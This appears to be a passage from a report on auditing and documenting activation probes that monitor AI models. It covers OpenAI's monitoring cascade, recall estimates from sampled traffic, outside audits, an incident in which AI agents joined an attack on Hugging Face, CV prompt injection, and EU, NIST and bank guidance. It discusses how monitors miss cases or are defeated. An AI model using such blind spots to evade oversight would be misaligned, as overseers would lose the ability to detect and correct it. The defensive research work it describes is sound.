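| New product or kind of traffic | Test new samples and reset the threshold | Thresholds transfer poorly between sets of prompts |

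*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a frozen probe can become outdated within one training run, so training against the monitor is one of the voiding changes. The last row is based on another of Tsatsos's tests, in which a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, even though the model had not changed.

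File hashes can trigger some of these responses automatically. If the evaluation report links to weights 7d1e and the server loads anything else, the server can switch the monitor from blocking to logging until someone has tested it. But a software update, a new graphics processor or a new product changes none of the seven files in the example. A developer can cover the software and hardware by writing the serving configuration to a file and hashing that file too. Such details are easy to overlook. Tsatsos, for example, did not fix the version of the software library that ran the models, and reported the version from a check made after the experiments. New traffic does not change any file, so the operator has to watch the flag rate to detect its effects.

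A quick recheck compares the new set-up with the old one on stored prompts. The developer runs about 300 prompts whose scores are in the record, counts the changed verdicts and measures the average shift in score. If no verdict changes, the true rate of changed verdicts on similar prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. Many of the prompts should have scores near the threshold, because a small shift can change the verdict only on those. The developer runs the full tests if there is any consistent shift in scores or if more than a few verdicts change.

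The full tests measure recall for each kind of misuse and the false positive rate on recent harmless traffic, both at the threshold in use. For a latent, they also measure how many of the stored example passages still activate it and whether its density has changed. The tests should finish before the new model goes live. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis of AI companies' internal monitoring. In that analysis, a replacement model behaves differently immediately, but the monitor evaluates it against the old model until someone updates the rules.

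A company with many probes may have to decide which to test first. Duan trained a program to predict how much an update would damage each probe, using facts available beforehand, such as the probe's layer and original accuracy. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the probes, the program's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. It did little better than a lookup table on models it had not seen before, and Duan recommends it only for setting priorities.

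Repairing a failed probe with Duan's realignment method requires activations from the old and new models on the same prompts. A developer must therefore either store the old model's activations before switching it off or keep the old model available. The repair also adds a file, the matrix that maps new activations onto old ones, which needs its own hash and new error rates.

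## OpenAI's probe layer: auditing a monitor on live traffic and from outside

Stored tests show whether a probe still recognises the kinds of cases its developer has already collected, but not how many cases it misses in live traffic, which nobody has labelled in advance. OpenAI can partly find this out for its own agents by having a second monitor review everything the probes flag and a random share of what they don't.

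### A first filter tuned to catch as much as possible

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) places activation probes in "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system. In the next layer, a language model reviews what the probes flag, and investigative agents then examine what the model flags. This is a cascade, like the one Google tested for Gemini. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means some false alarms. This suits a first filter, because the language model can dismiss a false alarm but normally never sees a session that the probes do not flag.

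OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of unflagged traffic. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the post, says the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Developers have no labelled examples of these unknown forms.

The sample can nearly double the reviewer's work. If agents run a million sessions and the probes flag 50,000 of them, the reviewer reads those 50,000 and another 47,500 drawn from the rest. The total, 97,500, is still less than a tenth of all sessions.

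Two workloads skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. They are frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which may mean that the probes would flag too much of this traffic to save any work. A recall figure for the probe layer would not cover these workloads.

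When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI also keeps the sample in training and leaves the reward unchanged. This matters for a probe's record because training a model against its monitor is one of the changes that should void the record.

Little else about the probes is public. Neither press account gives the number of probes, their hook points, training examples or thresholds, the share of traffic they flag, or the number of cases found in the 5% sample. The headings of OpenAI's post list three ways of evaluating the monitoring system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Diario TI reports that the post gives no numerical detection rates.

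### What a 5% sample can show

Suppose the probes flag C sessions that turn out to be real cases, and reviewers find k more in a random share s of the unflagged sessions. Each case in the sample stands for 1/s cases in the unflagged traffic, so

estimated missed cases = k/s

estimated recall = C/(C + k/s).

With C = 190, k = 1 and s = 0.05, the estimate is 20 missed cases, and recall is 190/210, or about 90%. (All the case counts here are invented.)

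An estimate based on a single case is very uncertain. If the probes missed M cases, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ᴹ:

| Cases missed | True recall, with 190 caught | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 40% |
| 20 | 90% | 64% |
| 59 | 76% | 95% |
| 90 | 68% | 99% |

Finding exactly one missed case is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a total of 1 to 109 missed cases, or recall between 64% and 99.5%. Finding none would give an estimated recall of 100% but would rule out only 59 or more missed cases. A reader would learn very little from a record that reported "no misses found in a 5% sample" without the number of cases caught.

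More cases narrow the interval. If the probes caught 3,800 cases and reviewers found 20 in the sample, the estimate would still be 90%, but the interval would be roughly 86% to 94%. A developer that catches 190 cases a month would need 20 months to collect that many, and the model and probes would probably change during that time. The pooled estimate would then be an average across versions and might not be accurate for any of them.

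OpenAI could get an equally narrow interval much sooner from the two workloads that skip the probes, because the reviewer already checks that traffic. It could run the probes there without acting on their scores and count how many of the confirmed cases they flag. If they flagged 190 of 210, the interval would again be about 86% to 94%. But the result might not apply to other traffic, particularly if the probes respond unusually strongly to coding sessions.

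Another option is to sample more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 100,000 of a million unflagged sessions score just below it and contain 15 of the 20 missed cases. Reviewing 20% of those sessions and 3.3% of the rest takes the same 50,000 reviews as a uniform 5% sample, and reduces the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses from 19.5 to 14.3. But the chance of sampling at least one of the other five cases falls from 23% to 16%. Unfamiliar misbehaviour may well score far below the threshold, so this method would make the sample less useful for the purpose OpenAI gives for it.

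The formula also depends on what the 5% is a share of, which the press accounts describe only as "activity" or "traffic". If OpenAI samples sessions, each missed case has a 5% chance of selection. If it samples messages, a case that runs over 40 messages has an 87% chance of having at least one message sampled. Reviewers would then find about 17 out of 20 such missed cases, and a developer who multiplied 17 by 20 to estimate the total would report 340. A record should state the sampling unit as well as the rate.

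Even a small sample helps a developer interpret a change in the number of flags. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags during training to identify new behaviours and regressions. If a developer did this with a probe, a fall from 190 confirmed cases to 100 could look like better behaviour by the model. But if reviewers found one case in the first sample and five in the second, the estimated total would have fallen only from 210 to 200, and the probe's estimated recall would have fallen to 50%.

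All of these estimates leave out traffic that never enters the monitoring system. If the system covers 95% of sessions, the probes' recall on those sessions is 90%, and cases are equally common in the other 5%, the probes catch about 86% of all cases. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside exercise that focused largely on estimating this coverage for the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools, but a record needs to give a percentage instead of "most".

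### When the reviewer overlooks cases

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every real case it reads. Suppose instead that it recognises a share a of the real cases the probes flag and a share b of those they miss. If T is the number of real cases the probes flag and M is the number they miss, the estimate on average approaches

aT/(aT + bM).

If a and b are equal, they cancel, and the estimate of the probes' recall is still right. But b is probably smaller, because the cases a probe misses tend to be less obvious, and a language model may overlook them for the same reason.

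For example, the probes might flag 200 real cases and miss 100, for a true recall of 67%. The reviewer confirms 190 of the 200. The random sample contains five of the 100 missed cases, and the reviewer recognises one. The developer has 190 confirmed cases and one from the sample, the same figures that gave an estimate of 90%.

A developer can correct for this by planting known cases among the sessions the reviewer reads and measuring a and b. If the reviewer recognises 10 of 50 planted cases of the kind the probes miss, b is about 20%, and the one case in the sample represents 1/(0.05 × 0.2) = 100 missed cases. With a at 95%, the corrected recall is 200/300, or 67%. With only 50 planted cases, this result is compatible with a b between 10% and 34%, which would put recall anywhere from 50% to 77% before counting the uncertainty from the sample. The planted cases also have to resemble real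 misses, so confirmed misses from earlier traffic are the best source.

A reviewer can also make recall look too low by mistakenly confirming harmless sessions. If it does this for one in 10,000 of the 50,000 sampled sessions, it adds five false cases, which the formula scales up to 100 missed ones. A person should therefore check every case found in the sample.

Changing the reviewer can change a probe's estimated recall even if the probe stays the same. Diario TI reports that monitors based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on two other OpenAI models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the difference arose because it had optimised the instructions for Sol. If a better reviewer found three cases in the sample instead of one, the probes' estimated recall would fall from 90% to 76%. If the record omits the reviewer's version and instructions,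 a reader could wrongly conclude that the probes had got worse.

Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that depend on a reviewer in this way. Claude gives a short safety assessment after each of its responses. For the model Claude Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with the classifier, so a harmful conversation that Claude and the classifier both miss lowers neither figure. The paper also reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is a good reason not to treat any one classifier's flags as a complete list.

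### Five steps for an outside audit

A developer's own estimates depend on its choice of sample, reviewer and labels, so someone else should check them. An outside audit could have five steps, each with its own access requirements:

| Step | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Verify the files | The signed record, hashes computed on the live servers, and logged scores for the auditor's test prompts |
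| Rerun the stored tests | The test data and labels, and a way to run the recorded model and probe |
| Test on new data | A way to submit prompts and receive scores, with a guarantee that the developer will not keep the prompts |
| Inspect flags and non-flags | The full list of sessions, the right to choose the sample, and permission to read the sessions |
| Repeat one causal test | A way to change activations at the hook point and read the resulting output |

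None of these steps requires the model's weights to leave the company. The auditor can work on the premises or supply a program for employees to run under supervision.

Matching hashes confirm that the files are the ones in the record, but the live server may be using different ones. The auditor can send 20 prompts through the live system and compare the logged scores with scores from the verified files. Differences larger than rounding error would suggest that the server is using a different probe, model or serving configuration.

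To rerun the stored tests, the auditor should write new scoring code from the definitions in the record, because the developer's code would repeat any mistake in it. With the Gemini probes, for instance, new code based on the printed formula would have immediately exposed the missing averaging step. The auditor should also relabel a random sample of the test set without seeing the scores or the original labels.

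To test the probe on new data, the developer freezes the probe and its threshold before the auditor reveals any new cases. An auditor checking a claimed recall of 90% could write 100 cases and decide in advance to dispute the claim if the probe flags fewer than 85. If the claim is true, the auditor would wrongly dispute it 4% of the time. If the true recall is 80%, the auditor would correctly dispute it 87% of the time. The auditor should then report only the counts, because a developer who sees the cases can train on them, and the next audit would need new ones.

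An audit also needs real sessions, because new test cases may still differ from real use. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although models with better test scores also tended to do better in production.

**The audit should cover both flagged and unflagged sessions.** The developer first gives the auditor a hash of the complete list of sessions. The auditor then chooses a random seed, and a program uses it to draw the sample, so that neither side can influence the selection. The people reading the sessions should receive flagged and unflagged ones mixed together, without scores or verdicts.

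An auditor can quickly check whether the developer's confirmed cases are genuine by reading a random sample of flags, but a few hundred random non-flags will probably contain no missed cases. The auditor can make better use of most of the reading time by planting known cases to measure how many the reviewer catches, and by rereading sessions the reviewer found suspicious but dismissed.

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) shows why the choice of sample matters. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided 1,196 from a broader search, and the investigators significantly expanded and revised their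 report.

Wijk and colleagues also checked the transcripts for completeness against a separate record of the agents' messages. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor can check a list of monitored sessions against server or billing logs in the same way. If 100 randomly chosen log entries all appear in the list, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of entries are missing from it.

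The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents and sometimes took a while to catch the agents' errors. OpenAI's monitors can run on the same model. If an auditor and a developer review sessions with the same model, both may overlook the same cases, so their agreement is weak evidence that the probes missed nothing. An auditor should use a different model where possible and have people read a random sample of the sessions it dismisses.

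The auditor **repeats one causal test** from the record, choosing which one so that the developer does not know beforehand which to prepare. The auditor also generates new random directions as controls. This step needs the most access, because the auditor has to change the model's computation. If the record states that nobody tested the feature's causal effect, the auditor can instead confirm that the developer makes no causal claim elsewhere.

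### Keeping the model that a record describes

Four of the five steps require access to the model. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. After the incident, the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". No outsider could therefore recheck a probe or latent in that model, even with a complete record.

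Nothing suggests that such a record existed. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post on the incident, that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear in neither METR's report nor OpenAI's. This is weak evidence about what OpenAI did internally, but the published findings rest on transcripts and messages, which show what the agents wrote and did.

OpenAI had a good reason to restrict a model that had just taken part in an attack. The word "encrypted" suggests that it kept the weights and only blocked access to them. Rechecking a probe needs much less access than running an agent. To reproduce the activations for a recorded session, the model only has to process the existing text, without writing anything, using tools or connecting to a network. A company could decrypt the weights on an isolated machine and encrypt them again afterwards.

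Saving the activations is an alternative, but it takes a lot of storage. In a model with 5,376 numbers per token in a 16-bit format, like the Gemma model described earlier, one layer produces about 11 kilobytes per token, or about 28 terabytes for 1,300 sessions of two million tokens each. Saving one probe's score for every token would take only about 10 gigabytes, but nobody could use the scores to test a different probe. Saved activations would let someone test new probes at that layer, but not run a causal test, which requires the model to continue its computation.

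The same limitation affects tests on past incidents. Diario TI reports that OpenAI replayed the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running, and that no independent validation of the replay has appeared. A reviewer that reads text can work from old transcripts, but probes also need activations. Neither press account says whether the replay included the probe layer.

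According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts investigating serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A company can prepare for this by adding a retention entry to the feature record that states where it keeps the weights, serving software and probe files, who can authorise access, and when deletion is due. The company should postpone deletion while an incident is unresolved or a flag is disputed. If it cannot keep the model, the record should state the date after which nobody can repeat the recorded results.

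### What to publish and what to show only to auditors

Publishing details of a monitor lets outsiders find errors, but it can also help attackers, and the danger depends heavily on the kind of detail. Bailey and colleagues, whom Henry cites, made a probe miss every case, but they needed either the probe itself or influence over the model's training. Companies therefore have a strong reason to protect a probe's weights and any service that returns its scores. If an auditor is given access to such a service, the company should log the queries and shut the service down after the audit.

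A sampling rate seems much safer to publish. Knowing that OpenAI reviews 5% of unflagged traffic does not help anyone predict which sessions it will select, provided the random seed stays secret. Publishing the rate may also discourage repeated misuse. If the company samples sessions independently, the chance that the reviewer receives at least one of a person's unflagged misuse sessions is about 50% after 14 sessions and 95% after 59.

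It is harder to decide whether to publish error rates for particular kinds of attack. Customers need these rates to judge whether a monitor suits their use, but attackers can use them to see which methods work best. Google published detailed rates for its experimental Gemini probes, so other researchers can learn from the tests, but customers still don't have rates for the monitor they rely on.

A company could handle most of this conflict by giving different people different levels of access:

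| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, traffic covered and excluded, overall error rates with counts and intervals, sampling rate, reviewer version, date and scope of the last audit |
| Customers, in confidence | Error rates for their kind of use, known weaknesses, notice of changes |
| Outside auditors | Everything the five steps require, including thresholds and selected sessions |
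| A small internal team | Probe weights, the secret seed for the live sample, and routine access to sessions |

The law may give regulators further rights. According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. Such bodies can have full access without creating a security risk, but they belong to the organisation whose claims they check.

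The exercise that Rein and Kaufman describe already used two levels of disclosure. Its two participants, one from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had three weeks of access to OpenAI's codebase, internal documentation, and the monitors' instructions and configuration details. They also interviewed about a dozen employees. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report, and METR later published a summary.

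OpenAI could redact information it considered confidential from that summary, according to Diario TI, and it had a similar right over the August report. Redaction can protect users and security, but it could also hide an embarrassing result. The August report addresses this by stating at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Every public audit should include a statement like this from its auditors.

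Auditors also have to decide when to publish a weakness. Waiting until the company has fixed it protects users, but someone has to confirm the fix. Diario TI reports that METR originally said in its summary that all the vulnerabilities from the exercise had been fixed. METR corrected this on 29 October, and OpenAI now says it has fixed most of them and is still working on one. An audit report should distinguish fixes the auditor has tested from fixes the company has only reported.

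### Evaluators inside the company

Both outside projects at OpenAI were short, and neither assessed the expanded system the company described in October. Evaluators who work permanently inside a company could check a probe before an update replaces the old model, and draw new samples every month. They would also be present when an incident begins, before anyone restricts access to the model.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). By 19 November, the newsletter writer Zvi was referring in *AI #195* to "OpenAI's new somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests that an arrangement had begun and that he considered it incomplete. He doesn't say there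 who the evaluators are or what they can see, so it is unclear whether they can inspect the probes.

Embedded evaluators may find it harder to stay independent than visitors do. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly \$400,000. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return each day could feel this pressure more strongly. The agreement should therefore fix the length of the appointment, let the evaluators choose their own samples, and allow them to publish the results of each audit step, even if the company disagrees with them.

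## The EU AI Act and official guidance: what must be written down

OpenAI decided whether to let outside investigators in and could redact what they published, but a law can compel a developer to write down certain facts and show them to an authority. The EU AI Act of 2024 lists such facts in detail, but it does not mention probes, activations or latents. Its requirements for a feature's record depend on the product in which the feature runs.

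The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. General-purpose models, such as Gemini, can do many tasks. A company that offers a chatbot with a misuse probe will normally have only the duties for general-purpose models. If another company builds a hiring tool on the same model, the tool is high-risk and comes under the high-risk duties, which are more extensive.

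The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

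### A probe inside a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that uses an open language model to rank job applications. Some applicants hide instructions in their CVs, for example by writing in white text that the model should rank them first. The company therefore adds a probe that detects hidden instructions and sends suspicious CVs to a person.

Article 11 of the Act requires the company to draw up technical documentation before it sells the tool and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the contents. Several of its phrases fit a probe well:

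| Wording in Annex IV | Matching entry for the probe |
|---|---|
| "how software components build on or feed into each other" | Hook point, combining rule, what happens after a flag |
| "the versions of relevant software or firmware" | Serving software and its version |
| "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)" | Who marked the training CVs as containing hidden instructions, and by what rules |
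| "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons" | Results on held-out CVs, with the tester's name |
| "pre-determined changes to the AI system and its performance" | Planned retraining or a planned new threshold |

The probe in this example is clearly part of the documented system, because it determines which CVs go to a person. This would be less clear if the probe only logged its scores for the company's engineers. The company could then treat the probe as part of its arrangements for monitoring the tool after sale, which Annex IV covers in a separate entry. The same weights and threshold could get a full technical description in one product and only a sentence in another.

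Even a complete file could leave out the probe's error rates, since Annex IV's accuracy requirements apply to the whole system. Suppose 50 of 10,000 CVs contain hidden instructions and the probe misses 20 of them, or 40%. If the tool ranks all 20 wrongly, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, so the system's accuracy figure would not reveal the probe's miss rate.

**Suppliers.** If the company bought the probe from a firm like Goodfire, Article 25 requires the two to specify "by written agreement" what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. That agreement could cover most of the facts that the companies behind the Kimi K3 monitors would have to exchange. Suppliers who release tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A company that builds its monitor on a latent from an open SAE release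 might therefore have no legal right to ask the publisher for a missing seed or scale factor, although it would still have to document its own tool.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logged events must help identify risks and support monitoring after sale, but for most systems the Act doesn't list what each entry should contain. A company could log only the flags, but it couldn't then work out how many more CVs a lower threshold would have flagged, because it wouldn't have the scores of the unflagged ones. Logging every score with the versions of the model and probe would solve this with little extra effort.

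The minimum storage periods also differ. The provider has to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the tool goes on sale, but the logs for only six months, unless another law sets a longer period. If a rejected applicant complained after eight months, the company might still have the probe's test results but no record of how the probe scored that applicant's CV. These articles do not require the company to keep the model, and without it nobody could recompute the score.

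**Monitoring after sale.** Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how their systems perform, so that they can check whether the systems still comply with the Act. This duty covers the tool directly and the probe only indirectly. A careful provider would monitor the probe too, because if applicants found a way to hide instructions that it could not detect, its flag rate would fall, and the company could mistake this for a fall in cheating.

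The Act also gives outsiders a limited role in checking the documents. For a hiring tool, and for most of the other listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to read the file before the tool goes on sale. National authorities can check later, because Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. An authority could use that access to relabel a sample of CVs and recalculate the error rates, but it would first have to choose this tool from all those on the market.

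### General-purpose models and the code of practice

A probe that monitors a chatbot or a company's own agents comes under different rules. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation for these models, has nearly the same phrase about software components that feed into each other, but adds "where applicable".

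The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in some other way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

The code's chapter on safety and security treats a probe only as one kind of safeguard among many. Its examples of safeguards include "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs". This describes Google's cyber-misuse probes reasonably well, because they read activations to classify a user's prompt. A probe for deception or reward hacking fits less naturally, since it is meant to detect something that may not show in the input or the output. It would probably count under the last example, "other emerging safety mitigations".

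Signatories have to describe their safeguards, including the safeguards' limitations, in a report on the model that they give to the Commission's AI Office. They also have to keep a more detailed description for at least ten years and provide it if the AI Office requests it. The code has no list like Annex IV's of what the description of a safeguard must contain, so each company has considerable freedom to decide how much detail is enough. For example, a description could be the single sentence "Activation classifiers detect cyber misuse" or a document with the hook point, threshold and counts for nine test sets.

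The code's requirement to report limitations is probably the most useful one for a feature record. It also requires safeguards to be robust against people trying to defeat them. If Google deployed the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, it could hardly describe the probe's limitations honestly without mentioning that the probe missed 42% of adaptive attacks.

The code also provides for independent outside evaluators, though signatories can do without them in some circumstances. Their stated task is to evaluate the model's risks, and it does not include testing each safeguard separately. The Commission has wider powers under the Act and can request access to a model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It could presumably use these powers to rerun a probe's tests if the developer had kept what the tests need.

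### Official guidance on methods that are still new

A legal duty to monitor is hard to fulfil without agreed methods. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out to find where methods are missing. They wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

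Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A misuse probe contributes to security monitoring. A probe for reward hacking fits more naturally under functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. The probe must also continue to work as intended, so the developer has to monitor both the system and the probe.

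The gaps they identify would affect several entries in a feature record:

- Detecting drift, a gradual change in how a system performs, is difficult. A record can include the probe's flag rate and scores at launch for comparison, but no agreed rule says how large a change should trigger new tests.
- Logs are spread across different companies' infrastructure. With the Kimi K3 monitors, the host has the scores while the customer knows which flags were right.
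- Companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents. A probe depends on all three.
- Deceptive behaviour is hard to identify, which leaves developers short of confirmed cases for a test set.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* surveys problems and imposes no duties. It also lists how often to monitor as an open question, so a developer who writes "retest every three months" in a record has no official interval to compare it with.

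In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, a commentary for a law firm, Gauci (2026) points out a tension between the NIST findings and Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which makes monitoring compulsory. He summarises the findings as showing that no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes exist. That is stronger than the original, in which Rao and colleagues call validated methods and best practices "nascent". Still, he is right that a provider can write a monitoring plan that satisfies the wording of the Act and have no accepted way to show that the plan works.

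Gauci expects technical standards under the Act and clearer guidance from regulators to help close this gap. The high-risk duties have since been postponed, which gives standards bodies more time. He also mentions ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that requires certified organisations to have documented monitoring processes. Certification covers how a company manages its AI, so a customer could not learn from it whether a particular probe has a recall of 80% or 40%.

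The UK has taken a lighter approach. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a short introduction to the subject on 2 December 2026. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence to work out what it is doing and whether it is behaving as intended. Activations would count as other evidence. AISI also acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that how well they work, and where they fall short, is poorly understood, which is a good reason to record the limits of each one.

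AISI's earlier report, *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, states that developers have begun to use linear probes for some purposes in production, while more advanced methods of reading a model's internals remain experimental. The report describes methods that read internals as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

Those losses may already be happening. Since May, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have tracked the properties that make systems monitorable as AISI tests new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. If written reasoning and other visible evidence become less informative, developers will have to rely more on probes. A mistake in a probe's record will then do more harm, because fewer other monitors will catch the same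 cases.

None of this creates a legal duty in the UK. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) states that the institute wants to work out best practice with developers, not mandate requirements for them. This work could later inform formal standards. It could reasonably include a shared format for feature records, which developers could try without waiting for a law.

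### How banks keep track of their models

Banks have had to manage unreliable statistical models for much longer than AI companies have. They use these models to estimate which loans will fail and what assets are worth, and to flag payments that look like money laundering. US bank supervisors have published guidance on managing such models since at least 2011.

The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which many discussions of AI governance still cite. One of those agencies, the OCC, sent it to the chief executives of all national banks with a notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than \$30 billion in assets.

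It is unclear whether the guidance would cover a probe in a bank's chatbot. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, but includes other AI models. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates, and excludes simple arithmetic. Running a linear probe is simple arithmetic, but choosing its weights is a statistical procedure. A bank could therefore conclude that the guidance applies to the probe but not to the language model it monitors. A bank could also conclude that the probe is not covered, because the guidance focuses on financial harm and a misuse probe may have little to do with that.

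The gap may close, because KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

Three banking practices would be useful for monitoring features whether or not the guidance applies to them. The first is independent criticism, which the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge." It expects the people who do it to have enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. An outside auditor often has the expertise and independence, while an engineer on another team at the same company may have only the expertise.

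Validation normally comes before a model's first use. A reviewer examines whether the design makes sense, compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and keeps checking performance as products and customers change. For a probe, the reviewer would examine the labels and the choice of hook point, compare flags with confirmed cases, and repeat the comparison on new traffic. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, it should tell users about the limitations and consider limiting the model's use. An AI company could similarly limit a new probe by having it log scores without blocking anyone.

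The guidance also applies these principles to bought models, while recognising that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. The bank still needs to understand the vendor's development data and check the model's performance itself. A company that bought Goodfire's monitors could likewise test them on its own labelled sessions before relying on either published pair of error rates.

Another useful practice is the **inventory**, a central list of all the models a bank is using or developing. It should contain enough information to judge the risk of each model and of all of them together, because models can share a weakness. Suppose two probes for cyber misuse each miss 20 of the same 100 attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only about four attacks get past both. If both probes were trained on the same mislabelled examples, as many as 20 could. Separate records would list 80% recall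 for each probe in either case, so a reader would discover the shared weakness only by noticing that both records name the same data.

The 2011 letter called for documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. Its inventory included each model's purpose, restrictions on its use, the names of those responsible for developing and validating it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the model was expected to remain valid. It also covered recently retired models. The 2026 version describes documentation in two general sentences and gives no such list, so the withdrawn letter is the better source for designing a feature record.

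Companies may gradually remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, according to Help Net Security's account of the Oxford and SaferAI analysis. Even a working rule could easily have that record if the danger it covers is rare. An inventory that lists retired monitors would at least preserve the reason for each removal.

Banks do not have to follow the guidance. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

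### Audits and named owners

Several recent measures in the United States, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry, concern audits or risk reports more than the contents of technical documents. An audit requirement or a list of qualified auditors does not by itself determine whether the auditor sees a probe's threshold or only a statement that the company uses probes.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The external auditor could still check feature records if the companies include the monitors in the audit.

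California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and report on catastrophic risks from their own internal use of those models. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis found no publicly named person or team at the companies it examined with responsibility for these tasks or the power to pause or restrict a model. Someone inside each company may well have the job. But if a feature record names no owner, an auditor who finds a broken probe would not know who can switch it off or replace it with a slower check.

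### Do documents make monitoring more reliable?

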